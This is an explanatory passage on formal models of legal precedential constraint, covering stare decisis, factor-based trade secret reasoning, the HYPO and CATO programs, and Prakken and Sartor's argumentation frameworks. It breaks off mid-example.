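# Formal Models of Precedential Constraint: When Past Decisions Force a Result

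## What the models try to state: when past decisions bind

A formal model of precedential constraint is an exact account of how decided cases limit what a later decision maker may do. It takes a set of past decisions and the facts of a new case and, in the simplest setting, determines whether those decisions permit only one of two outcomes or both. The models grew out of computer programs of the late 1980s and 1990s that generated arguments about American trade secret cases, and many models still use trade secrets as their example.

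### Precedent in the common law

The models formalize a practice of courts in common law countries such as England and the United States, where a court's decision on a disputed point of law becomes part of the law and later courts have to follow it. Lawyers call this stare decisis, "standing by things decided". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* contrasts it with the way people treat their own past choices. Someone who settled a question last year can change their mind today, but a court usually can't. In the modern common law, it must follow even an earlier court's decision that it believes was wrong.

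Which courts a decision binds depends on the rank of the court that made it. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) uses the civil courts of England and Wales as its example. The Supreme Court binds every court below it, the Court of Appeal binds itself and the courts below it, and the county courts, at the bottom, bind no other court or themselves. A court with enough authority may overrule an earlier decision, which then is no longer binding. The simplest models leave out rank and overruling and treat all precedents as equal.

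Precedent matters outside the common law too. The French law of civil wrongs rests on five short articles of the Code Civil, but lawyers regularly cite a vast body of cases that interpret them.

Most court cases never become precedents because the parties disagree only about what happened, whereas a precedent settles a dispute about the law. In the judgment, the judge typically recites the facts, identifies the legal issue, reasons about it, rules on it and announces who wins. The ratio decidendi, or "reason for the decision", binds later courts. It is the proposition of law for which the case stands. Any other views the judge expresses are obiter dicta, or passing remarks, which later courts may disregard.

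In the encyclopedia's example of a ratio, a trustee wrongfully gives trust property to a recipient who knew nothing of the wrong and paid nothing. The court orders the recipient to give it back. Its ratio is that anyone who (i) receives trust property (ii) in breach of trust and (iii) without paying must restore it. In a later case, the recipient meets all three conditions but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let this recipient keep the property, on the ground that the loan makes a difference. Declining to follow a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference between it and the new case is called distinguishing.

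Distinguishing has two formal limits. The new ruling must keep the conditions of the old ratio and add to them, and it must still give the old result on the old facts. So the second recipient can't win merely by pleading good faith, since the first recipient also acted in good faith and lost. Within these limits, even a court that cannot overrule a precedent may distinguish it, so its duty is to follow the precedent or distinguish it.

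That freedom makes the doctrine hard to define precisely. Any two cases differ at least in when or where they happened, so precedent would bind no one if every difference were enough to distinguish a case. If no difference were enough, a ratio would work like a clause in a statute. Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, the paper that began research on constraint proper, observes that law students learn the technique early and fairly easily, but that its underlying logic has proved much harder to state clearly.

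### Why decisions do not fix their own reach

Courts rarely write down the ratio of a decision, and when one does, its exact wording does not bind later courts. Lawyers have to reconstruct the ratio from the whole judgment, and it is often hard to decide how general to make it. In one famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ratio could cover beverages, things people consume, articles for human use, or anything that can injure if made carelessly. All four descriptions fit the bottle, but the broader ones would make the decision apply to many more cases.

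Everyday resemblance is a poor guide to whether a past decision binds a new case. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon describes a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as relevantly similar to an automobile. The courts linked them because each was dangerous without looking it, a similarity nobody would find by comparing the objects.

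Judges also often leave their reasoning implicit, so several rationales fit the same decision, as Bench-Capon, Prakken and Sartor point out in *Argumentation in legal reasoning*. New cases seldom match an old one exactly, since they share some of its features, lack others and add some of their own. A list of facts and winners therefore doesn't fully determine what past decisions require in new cases, and a model has to add some principle for applying a decision to different facts.

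### Factors, cases and a fortiori reasoning

The models describe cases in a fixed vocabulary of factors. A factor is a legally relevant fact pattern that is present or absent in a case and favors one side. The standard list has 26 factors for trade secret disputes, 13 for each side, and comes from CATO, a program for teaching law students to argue with cases. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) places these factors between raw facts and legal conclusions. In one of its sample stories, a company keeps the details of its supplier network on a shared drive with no access controls. In another, a company does the same with a chemical formula. The trades and the information differ, but both stories share the factor that the plaintiff took no security measures.

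A factor favors an outcome without settling it. When the conditions of a legal rule hold, its conclusion ordinarily follows, but factors on both sides have to be weighed against each other. The absence of a factor does not normally help the other side. For example, Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* notes that the fact that a defendant bribed nobody can simply be neutral. When an absence does count, CATO represents it with a second factor, as *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) explains, so its catalog contains both "security measures" for the plaintiff and "no security measures" for the defendant. Features that come in degrees, such as the number of outsiders who learned the secret, are called dimensions and need separate models.

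A fact situation is the set of factors in a case before a court decides it. A precedent is a fact situation together with its outcome and, in some models, the court's reason for that outcome. A case base is the set of available precedents, and the focus case is the new case to be decided.

Writing cases down this way discards a lot of information, including any fact that no factor covers. It also moves the puzzle about the ginger beer to an earlier stage rather than solving it, since someone must still choose the factors and decide which of them a story contains. In exchange, we can compare two cases by comparing sets.

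The models rely mainly on a fortiori reasoning, which holds that if the focus case is at least as strong for the winning side as the precedent was, that side must win again. Suppose the plaintiff won the precedent. If the focus case has every factor that favored the plaintiff there, and no factor for the defendant that the precedent lacked, then the plaintiff should win here too. This inference assumes that adding a factor for one side never weakens that side's case. Bench-Capon accepts this assumption for CATO's factors but allows that it may fail in general.

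### Two trade secret precedents

American trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret. The owner, as plaintiff, sues someone who allegedly took or used the information wrongfully. Prakken's small example uses six of CATO's factors. A federal statute, *§1839. Definitions* (United States Code, 2021), helps explain why each factor favors the side it does. The Greek letters mark that side, π for the plaintiff and δ for the defendant.

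| Factor | Meaning | Connection with the law |
|---|---|---|
| deceived (π1) | The defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff | Misrepresentation is an improper means |
| bribed (π2) | The defendant got it by bribing the plaintiff's employee | Bribery is an improper means |
| measures (π3) | The plaintiff took security measures | The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the secret |
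| obtainable elsewhere (δ1) | Other sources offer the information | Readily ascertainable information is no trade secret |
| reverse-engineerable (δ2) | Someone could work the information out from the product | Reverse engineering is a lawful means |
| disclosed (δ3) | The plaintiff voluntarily told outsiders | Disclosure casts doubt on the effort to keep the secret |

The statute leaves plenty for courts to do. It gives no measure of how much security is reasonable, or of how easily someone must be able to find information elsewhere before it stops being a secret. Suppose that courts have decided two cases:

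- **c1**, which the plaintiff won: deceived, measures, obtainable elsewhere, disclosed.
- **c2**, which the defendant won: bribed, obtainable elsewhere, disclosed.

The defendant's factors are the same in both cases. The plaintiff won against them when deception and security measures were both present, but lost when bribery was the only factor in the plaintiff's favor.

Some new cases are now easy to decide. Suppose a focus case involves deception, bribery, security measures and disclosure. It has everything that helped the plaintiff in c1, plus a bribe, and unlike in c1, the information is not obtainable elsewhere. The plaintiff must therefore win a fortiori. If a case instead has the facts of c2 and the product is also reverse-engineerable, the defendant must win.

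The fact situation that Prakken labels F1 has four factors: bribed, measures, reverse-engineerable, and disclosed. It is weaker for the plaintiff than c1, because there was no deception and the product is reverse-engineerable. It is also weaker for the defendant than c2, because the plaintiff took security measures and the information is not obtainable elsewhere. Neither precedent forces a result, so F1 is an open case, a fact situation for which the case base permits either outcome. Neither decision ranks bribery against deception, though one may feel that they are equally bad.

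Most fact situations, like F1, remain open. Six factors allow 64 fact situations, counting the one with no factors. A fortiori reasoning from c1 settles eight of them and from c2 another four, which leaves 52 open. The full CATO list allows far more situations. It has 13 factors for each side, so each side has 8,192 possible sets of factors, and there are more than 67 million ways to pair a plaintiff's set with a defendant's set. CATO's own case base held 148 cases. A single decision settles many pairings, but Bench-Capon still expects that resolving every conflict would take more decisions than courts have ever made.

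A model can draw more from each precedent if it also includes the court's reason, but the facts and outcome again leave that reason underdetermined. In c1, the court may have relied on the deception, the security measures, or only the two together. When Prakken adds reasons to the example, the reason in c2 is that the information was obtainable elsewhere and disclosed. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) uses cases with the same factors and the same winners, but gives disclosure alone as the reason in c2. If disclosure alone outweighed bribery in c2, the defendant must win a new dispute in which bribery and disclosure are the only factors, but if it took both factors to outweigh bribery, c2 leaves the new dispute open.

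### Arguing, predicting and constraining

Someone who brings F1 to a computer program could want three different things from it.

HYPO, the first of the trade secret programs, and CATO after it were built to generate arguments from past cases. The plaintiff can cite c1, where security measures also helped the plaintiff win. The defendant replies that, unlike in c1, nobody was deceived and the product can be reverse-engineered, and cites c2, where the plaintiff had also disclosed the secret. The plaintiff answers that the information in c2 was available elsewhere and that security measures were not a factor in that case. This exchange helps a lawyer prepare for court, but because it ends without a winner, Prakken calls these systems primarily rhetorical.

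Someone might instead want to know who will probably win. Issue-Based Prediction, a later program from the research group that built CATO, predicts this. A prediction is correct if the court then decides that way.

Or they might ask whether the court has any choice, which is the question of constraint that Horty addressed. For F1, the court does have a choice.

A result that precedent forces is different from one that is certain to occur. A predictor could give the plaintiff a near-certain chance of winning F1, perhaps because courts dislike bribery, and a judgment for the defendant would still be consistent with c1 and c2. A court may also ignore a precedent that binds it, and a predictor that forecasts this is accurate about a decision the law did not permit. With this difference in mind, Di Florio and colleagues propose to check the output of a machine learning classifier against precedential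 constraint. Judges worry that such outputs are not guaranteed to be normatively correct, and a good record of past predictions would not provide that guarantee. A model of constraint cannot help decide a case once it has found the case open. Prakken explicitly treats arguing for an outcome that the precedents do not dictate as a separate problem, and considers balancing and trade-offs part of that problem.

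People who specify an AI system's behavior by examples also face the question of constraint. Each example pairs a situation with a verdict, much as a precedent pairs facts with an outcome. Whoever writes the examples needs to know which new situations they settle and which the system could decide either way without contradicting any example.

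## HYPO and CATO: programs that argue from trade secret cases

HYPO takes a description of a trade secret dispute and outlines an argument about it, citing past cases for both sides. Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed the program at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s, and Ashley's 1990 book *Modeling Legal Argument* describes it in full. CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley built at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s, uses a simplified version of HYPO's method to teach law students.

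### Dimensions and the claim lattice

HYPO's legal knowledge consists of a library of cases and a library of dimensions. *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device* (Rissland and Ashley, 1986) describes an early version with a dozen or so leading cases on software secrets and about 30 dimensions. Rissland and Ashley took the dimensions from law journal articles on how courts decide such disputes.

"Secrets voluntarily disclosed" is a typical dimension. It applies only if these prerequisites hold: the two companies compete, the defendant had access to the plaintiff's confidential product information, and the plaintiff told some outsiders about it. The dimension then measures the strength of the case by the number of outsiders, with fewer being better for the plaintiff. It also lists past cases in which the number mattered. When a case meets only some of a dimension's prerequisites, the dimension is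 a near miss.

Ashley and Rissland (1987), in *Compare and Contrast*, run the program on facts from a real dispute, Crown Industries v. Kawneer. Crown made hydraulic power packs for automatic doors and accused Kawneer of using its secrets in a competing product. But Crown had revealed details of the power pack to outsiders, so the disclosure dimension applies. The dimension for disclosures to people who promised to keep the secret is a near miss, since nobody had made Crown such a promise.

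HYPO then ranks past cases by how "on point" they are. One case is more on point than another if it shares with the new case every dimension that the other shares, plus at least one more. If two past cases each share a dimension with the new case that the other doesn't, neither ranks above the other, even if one shares more dimensions in total. The program arranges the cases in a claim lattice, a diagram with the new case at the top, the most on-point cases directly below it, and cases that share less further down.

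In Crown's lattice, the most on-point cases that either side could usefully cite are Midland-Ross and Yokana. Defendants won both after the plaintiffs had disclosed their secrets. A plaintiff won Data General, but HYPO classifies that case as only potentially most on point because the people the plaintiff told had agreed to keep the secret.

### Cite, respond, rebut

HYPO uses the lattice to generate an argument in three steps, or "plies". One side cites a precedent and points out what it has in common with the new case. The other side responds, and the first side may then rebut.

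In the Crown example, the defendant cites Midland-Ross and Yokana because the plaintiffs in those cases also told outsiders. The plaintiff responds that the company in Midland-Ross told 100 outsiders, while Crown told only a handful. The plaintiff also offers a counterexample, a precedent with the opposite outcome. In Data General, the plaintiff told 6,000 people and still won. The defendant rebuts this by distinguishing Data General, where the 6,000 had promised confidentiality.

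The plaintiff's first reply relies on a difference in degree, since both companies disclosed but one disclosed far more. A party can also distinguish a precedent by naming a strength or weakness that only one of the two cases has, as the defendant does in the rebuttal. The most powerful response is a counterexample more on point than the case the other side cited, which Roth (2003), in *Case-based reasoning in the law*, calls a trumping counterexample.

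The court that decided the real Crown case also relied on Midland-Ross, which Ashley and Rissland cite as agreement between program and court. This single example supports HYPO's choice of a case for the defendant to cite, but it does not test whether HYPO can determine which side should win.

### Hypothetical cases

HYPO owes its name to "hypos", the hypothetical cases that judges and law teachers use to test an argument. Rissland and Ashley studied how Justices of the United States Supreme Court do this. In Sony v. Universal, a lawyer argued that Sony was liable for selling video recorders because it knew that buyers would copy protected programs. A Justice asked whether it would matter if viewers could freely copy 10 percent of all programs, and then asked about 50 percent. The lawyer maintained that a single protected program would be enough. Asked next about a photocopier company that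 knows some people use its machines illegally, the lawyer had to agree that the company would be liable too. Each question keeps within the lawyer's rule while making the rule harder to defend. (Sony won.)

Dimensions let a program construct such sequences. HYPO can alter the facts so that a near-miss dimension applies, make the case stronger or weaker along a dimension, or set a dimension to an extreme value. It can also bring in a related dimension, or move the facts toward a decided case until that case becomes useful as a precedent.

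Rissland and Ashley demonstrate this on an invented dispute, Widget-King v. Cupcake, in which the plaintiff, Widget-King, has at first told nobody its secret. HYPO changes the facts so that Widget-King has told five outsiders, which makes the disclosure dimension apply. It then raises the number to 150 to weaken Widget-King's position, because the plaintiff in Midland-Ross lost after telling 100. Widget-King could still cite Data General, so the program can raise the number further, to 6,000, the highest in its case base, or to 10 million, the highest it accepts.

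HYPO can also change the hypothetical so that all the outsiders have signed nondisclosure agreements, which brings the case closer to Data General. But it has no information for deciding whether something disclosed to 10 million people is still a secret if they all promised not to repeat it. The program can find facts on which two dimensions favor opposite sides, but a person has to judge them. The precedents don't set a limit on the number of outsiders either, because Midland-Ross and Data General differ in the outsiders' promises as well as their number.

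An earlier version of HYPO produced one useful hypothetical by accident. It took a strong case about secret computer hardware and changed the secret to knowledge of how banks do their accounting. A precedent called Automated Systems had denied protection to knowledge of customers' business methods. The attorney using the program immediately noticed that this precedent was distinguishable, because the knowledge in the altered case was unique and gave its owner a large competitive advantage. Rissland and Ashley then added methods for producing such cases on purpose.

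Hypotheticals can also change which precedents are on point. If the people Crown told had promised confidentiality, the near-miss dimension would apply, and Data General would share two dimensions with Crown's case, while Midland-Ross and Yokana would share only one. The plaintiff could then cite Data General as a trumping counterexample to both, which Ashley and Rissland treat as a large shift in the plaintiff's favor.

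### CATO's factor hierarchy

CATO replaces dimensions with 26 factors that are either present or absent. This makes cases easier to describe and compare, but it rules out some arguments. In CATO, Crown and the plaintiff in Midland-Ross would both count as having disclosed their secrets, and Crown could not argue that it told far fewer people.

CATO has a factor hierarchy, a network that links factors to more abstract conclusions. The factors that describe a case are at the bottom. Intermediate conclusions, such as that the plaintiff made efforts to maintain secrecy, are above them, and the main legal issues, such as whether the information is a trade secret, are at the top. Each link either supports or opposes a conclusion, and is either weak or strong. Strong evidence against a conclusion blocks weak evidence for it. According to Roth's account, for example, security measures are weak evidence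 of an effort to maintain secrecy, and a waiver of confidentiality is strong evidence against it.

The hierarchy lets the parties argue about how much a difference matters. If a plaintiff cites a precedent in which the owner of the secret took security measures, the defendant can object that the plaintiff took none. A plaintiff who had a nondisclosure agreement can downplay this distinction by arguing that the cases match one level up in the hierarchy. The agreement and the security measures are both evidence of an effort to maintain secrecy. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the owner in the precedent had also waived confidentiality, so the effort there was doubtful too.

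Now suppose that the plaintiff had no agreement and had waived confidentiality. The defendant can then emphasize the distinction by arguing that the missing security measures are a sign of a broader difference, that one owner tried to keep the secret and the other did not.

CATO normally compares cases at the level of the conclusions directly above the factors, because a parallel such as "both involve a trade secret" would be too broad to convince anyone. It also avoids interpretations that the opponent could easily use to support their own side.

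### A full exchange over F1

F1, the open case from the running example, has four factors: bribed, measures, reverse-engineerable and disclosed. Prakken explains that in CATO, a side can cite a precedent it won if the precedent and the new case share at least one factor in that side's favor. The plaintiff can cite c1 because both plaintiffs took security measures. The shared disclosure also helps, since the plaintiff in c1 won despite it.

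The defendant distinguishes c1 by pointing out that F1 involves no deception and that its product could be reverse-engineered. The defendant has no reason to mention the two differences that make F1 stronger for the plaintiff, which are the bribe and that the information is not obtainable elsewhere. The defendant then cites c2 as a counterexample, since the plaintiff in c2 had also disclosed the secret. The plaintiff rebuts by distinguishing c2, where there were no security measures and the information was obtainable elsewhere.

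A three-step argument in HYPO's style would end here, but CATO can also argue about how important these differences are. Suppose its hierarchy links the six factors along the lines of the trade secret statute. Deception and bribery are both evidence of improper means. "Obtainable elsewhere" and "reverse-engineerable" are both evidence that others could get the information. Security measures are evidence of an effort to maintain secrecy, and disclosure is evidence against it. The opponent can use these links to downplay every distinction.

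| Distinction | Who raises it | How the opponent downplays it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in c1 but not in F1 | Defendant | Bribery in F1 is also evidence of improper means |
| Reverse-engineerable in F1 but not in c1 | Defendant | Others could get the information in c1 too, since it was obtainable elsewhere |
| Security measures in F1 but not in c2 | Plaintiff | The plaintiff in F1 also disclosed the secret, which casts doubt on the effort |
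| Obtainable elsewhere in c2 but not in F1 | Plaintiff | Others could get the information in F1 too, by reverse engineering |

The plaintiff can try to emphasize the security measures by arguing that the plaintiff in F1 made an effort to maintain secrecy and the plaintiff in c2 did not. In CATO, security measures are only weak evidence of such an effort, so a strong link from disclosure would block this interpretation. If both links are weak, the plaintiff can emphasize the distinction and the defendant can downplay it. The defendant can't emphasize the missing deception in the same way, because the bribe already supports a finding of improper means in F1.

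F1 remains open, although restating the factors as intermediate conclusions makes it look just like c1 and so seems to favor the plaintiff. That restatement treats a bribe as a substitute for deception. Neither precedent compares the two, and the hierarchy records only that each is evidence of improper means. A judge could accept that both were improper and still think that deception was worse.

### CATO in the classroom

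CATO was made to teach beginning law students how to choose useful precedents and which differences between cases to raise. In *An Instructional Environment for Practicing Argumentation Skills*, Aleven and Ashley describe how it gives students an abstract representation of the text of each case so that they can concentrate on the argument. In *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, Aleven explains that CATO is based on the hypothesis that a tutoring program can teach complex argument skills if it generates new examples from a model of argument. Students worked on an induction task and a written argument task, and could ask CATO for examples while working.

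The main trial of CATO ran for three weeks in a first-year legal writing course at the University of Pittsburgh. In *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, Aleven and Ashley (1997) compared students who used CATO with small groups taught by an experienced instructor. CATO's students improved significantly in basic argument skills, about as much as the instructor's students did, but the instructor's students did better on a more advanced writing assignment.

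Small groups with an experienced teacher are a demanding comparison, so CATO's result on basic skills is good. It is evidence that a program can teach the argument moves. The trial did not test whether courts would find the arguments convincing or whether the better argument would win.

The original CATO explained good and bad examples to teach students how to distinguish cases. *Teaching Case-Based Argumentation Concepts Using Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations* (Ashley, Desai and Levine, 2002) compares this version with one in which students learned the skill by taking part in an argument.

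### Why neither program names a winner

HYPO was designed not to give a verdict, because Ashley and Rissland held that legal disputes seldom have one right answer and that a program should present the alternatives. In a passage of his book that Roth quotes, Ashley denies that the law has any "weighting scheme or function" that would produce the right answer from competing factors. CATO's hierarchy likewise stops at issues such as whether the information is a trade secret, and leaves out the final question of whether the defendant is liable.

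HYPO assesses how strong each side's argument is. It treated the original Crown case as strong for the defendant because only the defendant could cite any of the most on-point cases. But this assessment doesn't show whether an outcome is forced because, as Prakken points out, ranking cases by on-pointness ignores which side each shared factor favors.

Ranking cases by shared factors can mislead, as the running example shows. If we remove the bribe from F1, the remaining factors are security measures, reverse-engineerability and disclosure. The new case shares security measures and disclosure with c1, but only disclosure with c2, so c1 alone is most on point and the plaintiff's argument looks strong. Yet the plaintiff's position is weaker than in c1, because there was no deception and the product is reverse-engineerable. The precedents allow either outcome.

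The opposite can happen too. In a case with deception, bribery, security measures and disclosure, the plaintiff must win a fortiori from c1. But the case shares bribery with c2 and not with c1, so neither precedent is more on point, and each side can cite a top-ranked case. The defendant's precedent, c2, ranks this high because it shares the bribery factor, even though bribery favors the plaintiff.

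Looking for the precedent with the fewest differences doesn't help either, because F1 has two relevant differences from c1 and two from c2. More generally, Prakken proves that if precedents for opposite sides both have relevant differences from a new case, neither set of differences contains the other. To choose between the precedents, someone has to decide which differences matter more.

Ashley's book defined relevant differences between cases for HYPO. When two equally on-point precedents supported the same side, the program preferred one that the opponent could not distinguish. Prakken suggests using that definition as a test of constraint, so that an outcome is forced if some precedent with that outcome has no relevant differences from the new case. Turning HYPO into a model of constraint would therefore have taken little change, but Ashley and Rissland were working on a different problem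 and didn't do it.

A program that cited only precedents that cannot be distinguished would lose much of what HYPO and CATO can do. Roth's model has this restriction, because it follows a precedent only if the new case supports the outcome at least as strongly as the precedent did. The model therefore reaches definite conclusions, but Roth leaves open whether courts actually use precedent this way. In F1, the restriction would leave both sides with no case to cite, even though any competent lawyer would cite c1 for the plaintiff and c2 for the defendant.

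## Prakken and Sartor: precedents as rules, priorities and moves in a dialogue

HYPO and CATO encode their knowledge of legal argument in procedures, which makes it hard to prove anything about what a set of precedents implies. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor started from logic instead. They had built a formal system for arguing with rules that conflict or have exceptions, as statutory rules often do, and they extended it to cases in *Modelling Reasoning with Precedents in a Formal Dialogue Game* (1998). Researchers had long treated rules and cases as rival approaches. Bench-Capon writes in *Some Observations on Modelling Case Based Reasoning With Formal Argument Models* that the 1998 proposal convinced him they are two ways of expressing the same reasoning.

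### Two rules and a priority

Each precedent becomes three statements. The first is a rule that the plaintiff wins if all the factors favoring the plaintiff in that precedent are present. The second is the matching rule for the defendant. The third gives the winner's rule priority over the loser's.

| Precedent | Plaintiff's rule | Defendant's rule | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | deceived and measures ⇒ plaintiff wins | obtainable elsewhere and disclosed ⇒ defendant wins | Plaintiff's rule |
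| c2 | bribed ⇒ plaintiff wins | obtainable elsewhere and disclosed ⇒ defendant wins | Defendant's rule |

The arrow marks a defeasible rule, whose conclusion follows unless an exception applies or a stronger rule opposes it. A rule that is outweighed in one case can therefore still decide another. The plaintiff in c2 lost, but "bribed ⇒ plaintiff wins" would still decide a case in which nothing supported the defendant.

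Both cases yield the same rule for the defendant, so their priorities combine into a single ordering. The combination of deception and security measures outranks the combination of availability elsewhere and disclosure, which outranks bribery.

A precedent can also contain arguments in several steps, with a separate priority for each point the court had to settle, so a party can cite a case for an intermediate conclusion alone. But as Roth points out, readers may not be able to tell from the outcome which priorities the court applied. Suppose a plaintiff took security measures, disclosed the secret anyway, was deceived, and won. The court may have thought the measures showed a sufficient effort to maintain secrecy, or it may have thought the effort insufficient but held that the deception mattered more. In a new case with the same measures and disclosure but no deception, the first reading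 helps the plaintiff and the second helps the defendant.

### Broadening a rule and distinguishing a case

The rules from c1 and c2 seldom fit a new case exactly. In F1, the open case with bribery, security measures, reverse-engineerability and disclosure, the plaintiff can't use the rule from c1 because nobody was deceived. Prakken and Sartor allow the plaintiff to broaden the rule by dropping the condition that F1 fails to meet:

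measures ⇒ plaintiff wins

This is how Prakken and Sartor model drawing an analogy. The plaintiff adds a new premise to the dispute and in effect claims that the deception in c1 was not needed for the result.

The defendant can then distinguish c1 by adding a premise about the dropped condition. Roth calls this distinguishing weak or strong. Weak distinguishing blocks the broadened rule from applying when there is no evidence of deception. Strong distinguishing also treats the lack of deception as a reason for the defendant to win. The two sides then have rules with opposite conclusions, and someone must decide which has priority.

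In HYPO, another distinction was that the product in F1 is reverse-engineerable and the one in c1 was not. In Prakken and Sartor's model, the defendant can use that fact only through a separate rule. Neither c1 nor c2 contains one, so the defendant would have to draw it from another precedent or from background knowledge.

### Arguments and the grounded extension

An argument in this system is a chain of facts and rules that ends in a conclusion. One argument can attack another by rebutting it (reaching the opposite conclusion) or by undercutting it (concluding that one of its rules does not apply). An undercutting attack always succeeds, but a rebuttal fails if the argument it attacks has priority. A successful attack is called a defeat, and A strictly defeats B if A defeats B but B does not defeat A.

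We can determine which arguments survive from the pattern of attacks alone, ignoring the arguments' content. An argumentation framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, is a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which arguments attack which. In systems with priorities, the relation includes only the successful attacks.

Prakken (2019) gives the standard definitions in *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+*. A set S defends an argument A if, for every argument B that defeats A, some member of S defeats B. The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. With finitely many arguments, we can compute it by starting from the empty set and repeatedly replacing the current set with the set of all arguments it defends, until nothing changes. The first round accepts every argument that nothing defeats, and each later round adds any further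 arguments that the accepted ones defend.

Take three arguments about F1:

- **A:** The plaintiff took security measures, so by the broadened rule the plaintiff wins.
- **B:** There is no evidence of deception, so the broadened rule does not apply.
- **C:** A witness heard the defendant lie to get the secret, so there was deception.

With only A and B, nothing defeats B, so the grounded extension contains B alone. When the plaintiff adds C, which nothing defeats, C defeats B and thereby defends A, so the grounded extension becomes {A, C}.

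When two arguments defeat each other and no other argument defeats either of them, neither is in the grounded extension. Suppose that in F1 the plaintiff argues from all the factors on its side, the bribe and the security measures, and the defendant argues from all of its own, reverse-engineerability and disclosure. The precedents rank neither argument above the other, so the two defeat each other and the grounded extension is empty.

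### A game for testing claims

Prakken and Sartor's dialogue game tests whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension. A proponent opens with an argument for a claim, and an opponent replies with an argument that defeats it. They take turns until one has no move left and loses. The claim is justified if the proponent can win whatever the opponent does.

The opponent's arguments only have to defeat the proponent's previous argument, but the proponent's replies must strictly defeat the opponent's, and the proponent may not repeat an argument. If the facts of c1 recur, the plaintiff wins at once, because the defendant's rule has lower priority and can't defeat the plaintiff's. In F1, if each side argues from all of its factors, whichever side is the proponent loses, because a standoff is enough for the opponent. So failing to prove that the plaintiff must win doesn't prove that the defendant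 must.

HYPO has no such asymmetry. In *Formalizing Practical Argumentation*, a lecture on the work, Prakken (1998) calls HYPO's debates descriptive and the new game normative, because the game is meant to test a claim rather than produce a realistic dispute.

The outcome of the game depends on which premises are allowed. If every possible distinction is allowed, no analogy can justify a claim, because the other party can distinguish any broadened rule by pointing to the condition that was dropped. Prakken and Sartor therefore also define winning at a given stage of an actual dialogue, using only the premises that the parties have introduced so far. The plaintiff in F1 is winning after broadening the rule from c1, but is losing once the defendant points out that nobody was deceived.

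Roth says that Prakken and Sartor do not regard the weakness of analogies as a serious drawback, because the law gives judges discretion to evaluate the parties' arguments. The judge can add priorities to the dispute, just as the parties add rules. This is a plausible account of what happens in court, but it means that the result in a case like F1 comes from the priorities the judge adds, not from the precedents.

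### Precedents as links between two orders

In his 1999 paper, Bench-Capon leaves the dialogue aside and examines what the priorities alone imply. He assumes that factors are either present or absent, and that adding a factor for one side always makes that side's rule stronger. This gives each side a partial order of its rules, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. For example, deception with bribery ranks above either factor alone, but neither factor alone ranks above the other.

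Before any court has decided a case, the plaintiff's order and the defendant's are separate. Each precedent adds a link between them, and a new case is settled if a path of rankings connects the two sides' factors. In the case with deception, bribery, security measures and disclosure, the path runs through c1:

{deceived, bribed, measures} > {deceived, measures} > {obtainable elsewhere, disclosed} > {disclosed}

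The middle step is the decision in c1, and the other two come from the assumption about added factors. The three together form the a fortiori argument. For F1, no path connects {bribed, measures} with {reverse-engineerable, disclosed} in either direction. Bench-Capon concludes that the decision maker can then decide either way, although some arguments may be more persuasive than others.

The orders also show when precedents conflict. Suppose a court now decides for the defendant in a case with deception, security measures and disclosure. Disclosure alone would then outrank deception with security measures, although c1 already implies the reverse. We can't remove this cycle by treating the two sides as equally strong, because courts have decided that they are not. Bench-Capon offers three explanations. The law may have changed, in which case c1 should be dropped; the new decision may be a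 mistake, in which case it should be ignored; or the analysis may have missed a factor that explains the difference. Horty later defined constraint by requiring that a new decision not introduce such a conflict.

Unlike Bench-Capon, Prakken and Sartor did not assume that more factors for a side always make it stronger. Prakken retells their counterexample, about a jogger, in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but rain on a hot day may be so pleasant that the two together are a reason to go. Similarly, if two witnesses belong to a group whose members are more likely to back each other up when lying, their agreement is weaker evidence than either statement alone.

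Rules can express this, because "hot ⇒ don't run" and "rain ⇒ don't run" do not imply a rule for hot and rainy days. Someone can add "hot and rain ⇒ run" as an exception to both. But if single-factor rules imply nothing about combinations, someone has to assess each combination separately, and the number of combinations doubles with every new factor. Prakken and Sartor compromise by letting the assumption hold by default. Adding a bribe to the facts of c1 would then normally strengthen the plaintiff's case, and anyone who disagreed would have to give a reason.

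The orders also require factors that are either present or absent. Prakken and Sartor's own example, a tax dispute, fits this requirement poorly because it involves the length of a stay abroad, which is a matter of degree.

### Argument schemes in ASPIC+

The 1998 system represents everything a lawyer does with a precedent as a manipulation of rules. Later work keeps the moves of HYPO and CATO recognizable by describing them as argument schemes, which are standard patterns of argument that come with standard objections. Wyner and Bench-Capon's *Argument Schemes for Legal Case-based Reasoning* first identified such schemes in the existing programs. *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+*, by Prakken, Wyner and colleagues (2013), then formalized them using ASPIC+, a general method for building arguments from premises and rules and turning those arguments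 into an argumentation framework.

In the main scheme, the plaintiff cites a precedent that was decided for the plaintiff. The plaintiff infers from it that the plaintiff factors shared by both cases outweigh the shared defendant factors, and concludes that the plaintiff should win again. The defendant can undercut this argument with a plaintiff factor found only in the precedent or a defendant factor found only in the new case. The plaintiff can then downplay the difference, as in CATO, by substitution, where a related factor for the same side replaces another, or by cancellation, where an opposing factor offsets it.

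Prakken and colleagues try the schemes on a dispute over a cocktail. Tony Mason, a bartender, invented Lynchburg Lemonade and told a Jack Daniel's sales representative about it, and the distillery later built a national promotion around the drink. Could Mason cite Bryce, a case in which a software company won after showing its product to a prospective customer who copied it? There are three distinctions:

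- Others could reverse-engineer Mason's recipe. The uniqueness of the drink cancels this.
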